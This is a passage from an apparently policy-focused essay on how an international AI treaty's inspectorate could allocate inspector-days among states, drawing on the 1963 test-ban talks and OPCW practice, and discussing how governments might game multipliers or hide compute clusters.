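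The mixed rules also leave the inspectorate with very different amounts of discretion. If it distributes 70% of the budget by the square-root formula and the rest freely, State 4 could get anything from 712 to 3,712 days. If each ceiling is one and a half times the square-root share, State 4 could get at most 1,526. Under the bounded multiplier, a state's days can rise by more than its multiplier. If State 4 had an m of 1.5 and every other state had an m of 0.6, State 4 would get 2,207 days, more than double its original share. A treaty that uses multipliers should therefore limit the change in each state's days as well.

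### Who decides the total

None of these formulas determines whether the budget should be 10,000 inspector-days or 5,000. Governments faced the same problem in early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Earthquake sensors could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven.

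Daley describes each number as a political judgment about how much uncertainty the government should accept, rather than the result of a scientific calculation. Both sides knew that inspections could allow spying as well as provide reassurance. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, though the difference between the numbers was not the only obstacle. The treaty that the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

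Three or seven inspections a year were probably too few to give much assurance on their own. Suppose the sensors picked up 50 doubtful events in a year, one of which was a test. Three random inspections would have a 6% chance of reaching it, and seven a 14% chance. Inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious events, but they would still miss many tests.

The size of the budget can also matter more than how inspectors divide it. If each inspector-day in State 4 has a 0.1% chance of exposing a violation, 1,518 days give a 78% chance of catching it. The chance falls to 64% without the extra days for unresolved questions, and to 53% with those days but half the total budget. Governments could substantially weaken an AI inspectorate by cutting its funds without changing the formula, so the treaty should tie the budget to total installed compute or to a minimum chance of detection.

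### What can go wrong

Governments would pressure the people who set the multipliers. With an m of 0.6, State 3 avoids 459 days of inspection a year, and its diplomats would work hard to keep that multiplier. The inspectorate can make this harder by relying on facts that a government can check for itself, such as the date a register arrived, and by giving each state written reasons for every adjustment. An auditor like the one proposed for the IAEA could compare the reasons across states.

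The chemical inspectorate goes further and leaves the final choice to a computer. Gulay and Forman explain that the staff freeze the data before the head of the OPCW runs the program that draws the sites. Nobody can then ask for a more favorable result. Before the freeze, however, the staff run several simulations and look at the geographical distribution. This helps them catch errors, but it could also tempt someone to adjust the selection weights until the result suits them. An AI inspectorate should fix its selection weights before running any simulation.

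A bad score can also perpetuate itself, because inspectors who visit more often find more faults. After 108 of its 200 industrial inspections in 2024, the OPCW recommended that the inspected state add information to its declarations. At that rate, a state with 20 visits would collect about 11 such recommendations and a state with 30 would collect about 16, even if their records were equally good. The inspectorate should therefore count faults per visit. It could also move m halfway back to 1 after each year without new problems, so that a score of 1.5 would become 1.25 after one year and about 1.13 after two. A state has less reason to improve if it can't realistically lower its score, as Cason and Gangadharan's experiment with Harrington's model suggests.

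Unresolved questions should not fade in this way, or State 4 could refuse to answer for a few years until they no longer counted. Cooley and Moran recommend that the IAEA first help an uncooperative state improve, often with training, and carry out extra checks where necessary until cooperation is acceptable. But State 4 may never be able to prove that its chips burned in a fire, even if they did, so the inspectorate should set a deadline for its investigation. It should then either close the question or report it to the parties, who can decide what to do.

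State 3 might also open its declared sites to earn a low m while it builds a hidden cluster. Cooley and Moran would let voluntary openness replace other checks only when it meets the same technical objective. Suppose half of State 3's formula days go to declared sites and half to searching for hidden ones. If its openness reduces only the first half, its m rises from 0.6 to 0.8, and it gets 885 days instead of 679. The inspectorate should also be able to raise m between annual reviews if access gets worse.

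Finally, inspectors may neglect states with little compute. In the example, State 5 gets only 83 days under the proportional formula. The square root helps, and so would a fixed minimum for each state, like the 1 in the OPCW's formula. Gulay and Forman report that the OPCW also has a policy on geographical spread, which is to inspect at least half of the states with inspectable sites each year, and preferably 60%, and to leave no such state without an inspection for more than about eight years. The 2022 plan covered 53% of these states.

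That policy does nothing about states that declare no sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, and 80 of them have industrial sites open to routine inspection. In an AI agreement, a state that declared no large clusters would have a C of zero and get no inspection days under either formula. That would make it an attractive place to hide a cluster. The inspectorate could set aside 300 of its 10,000 days for 50 six-day visits to such states, choosing them partly at random and partly from records of chip shipments and power use.
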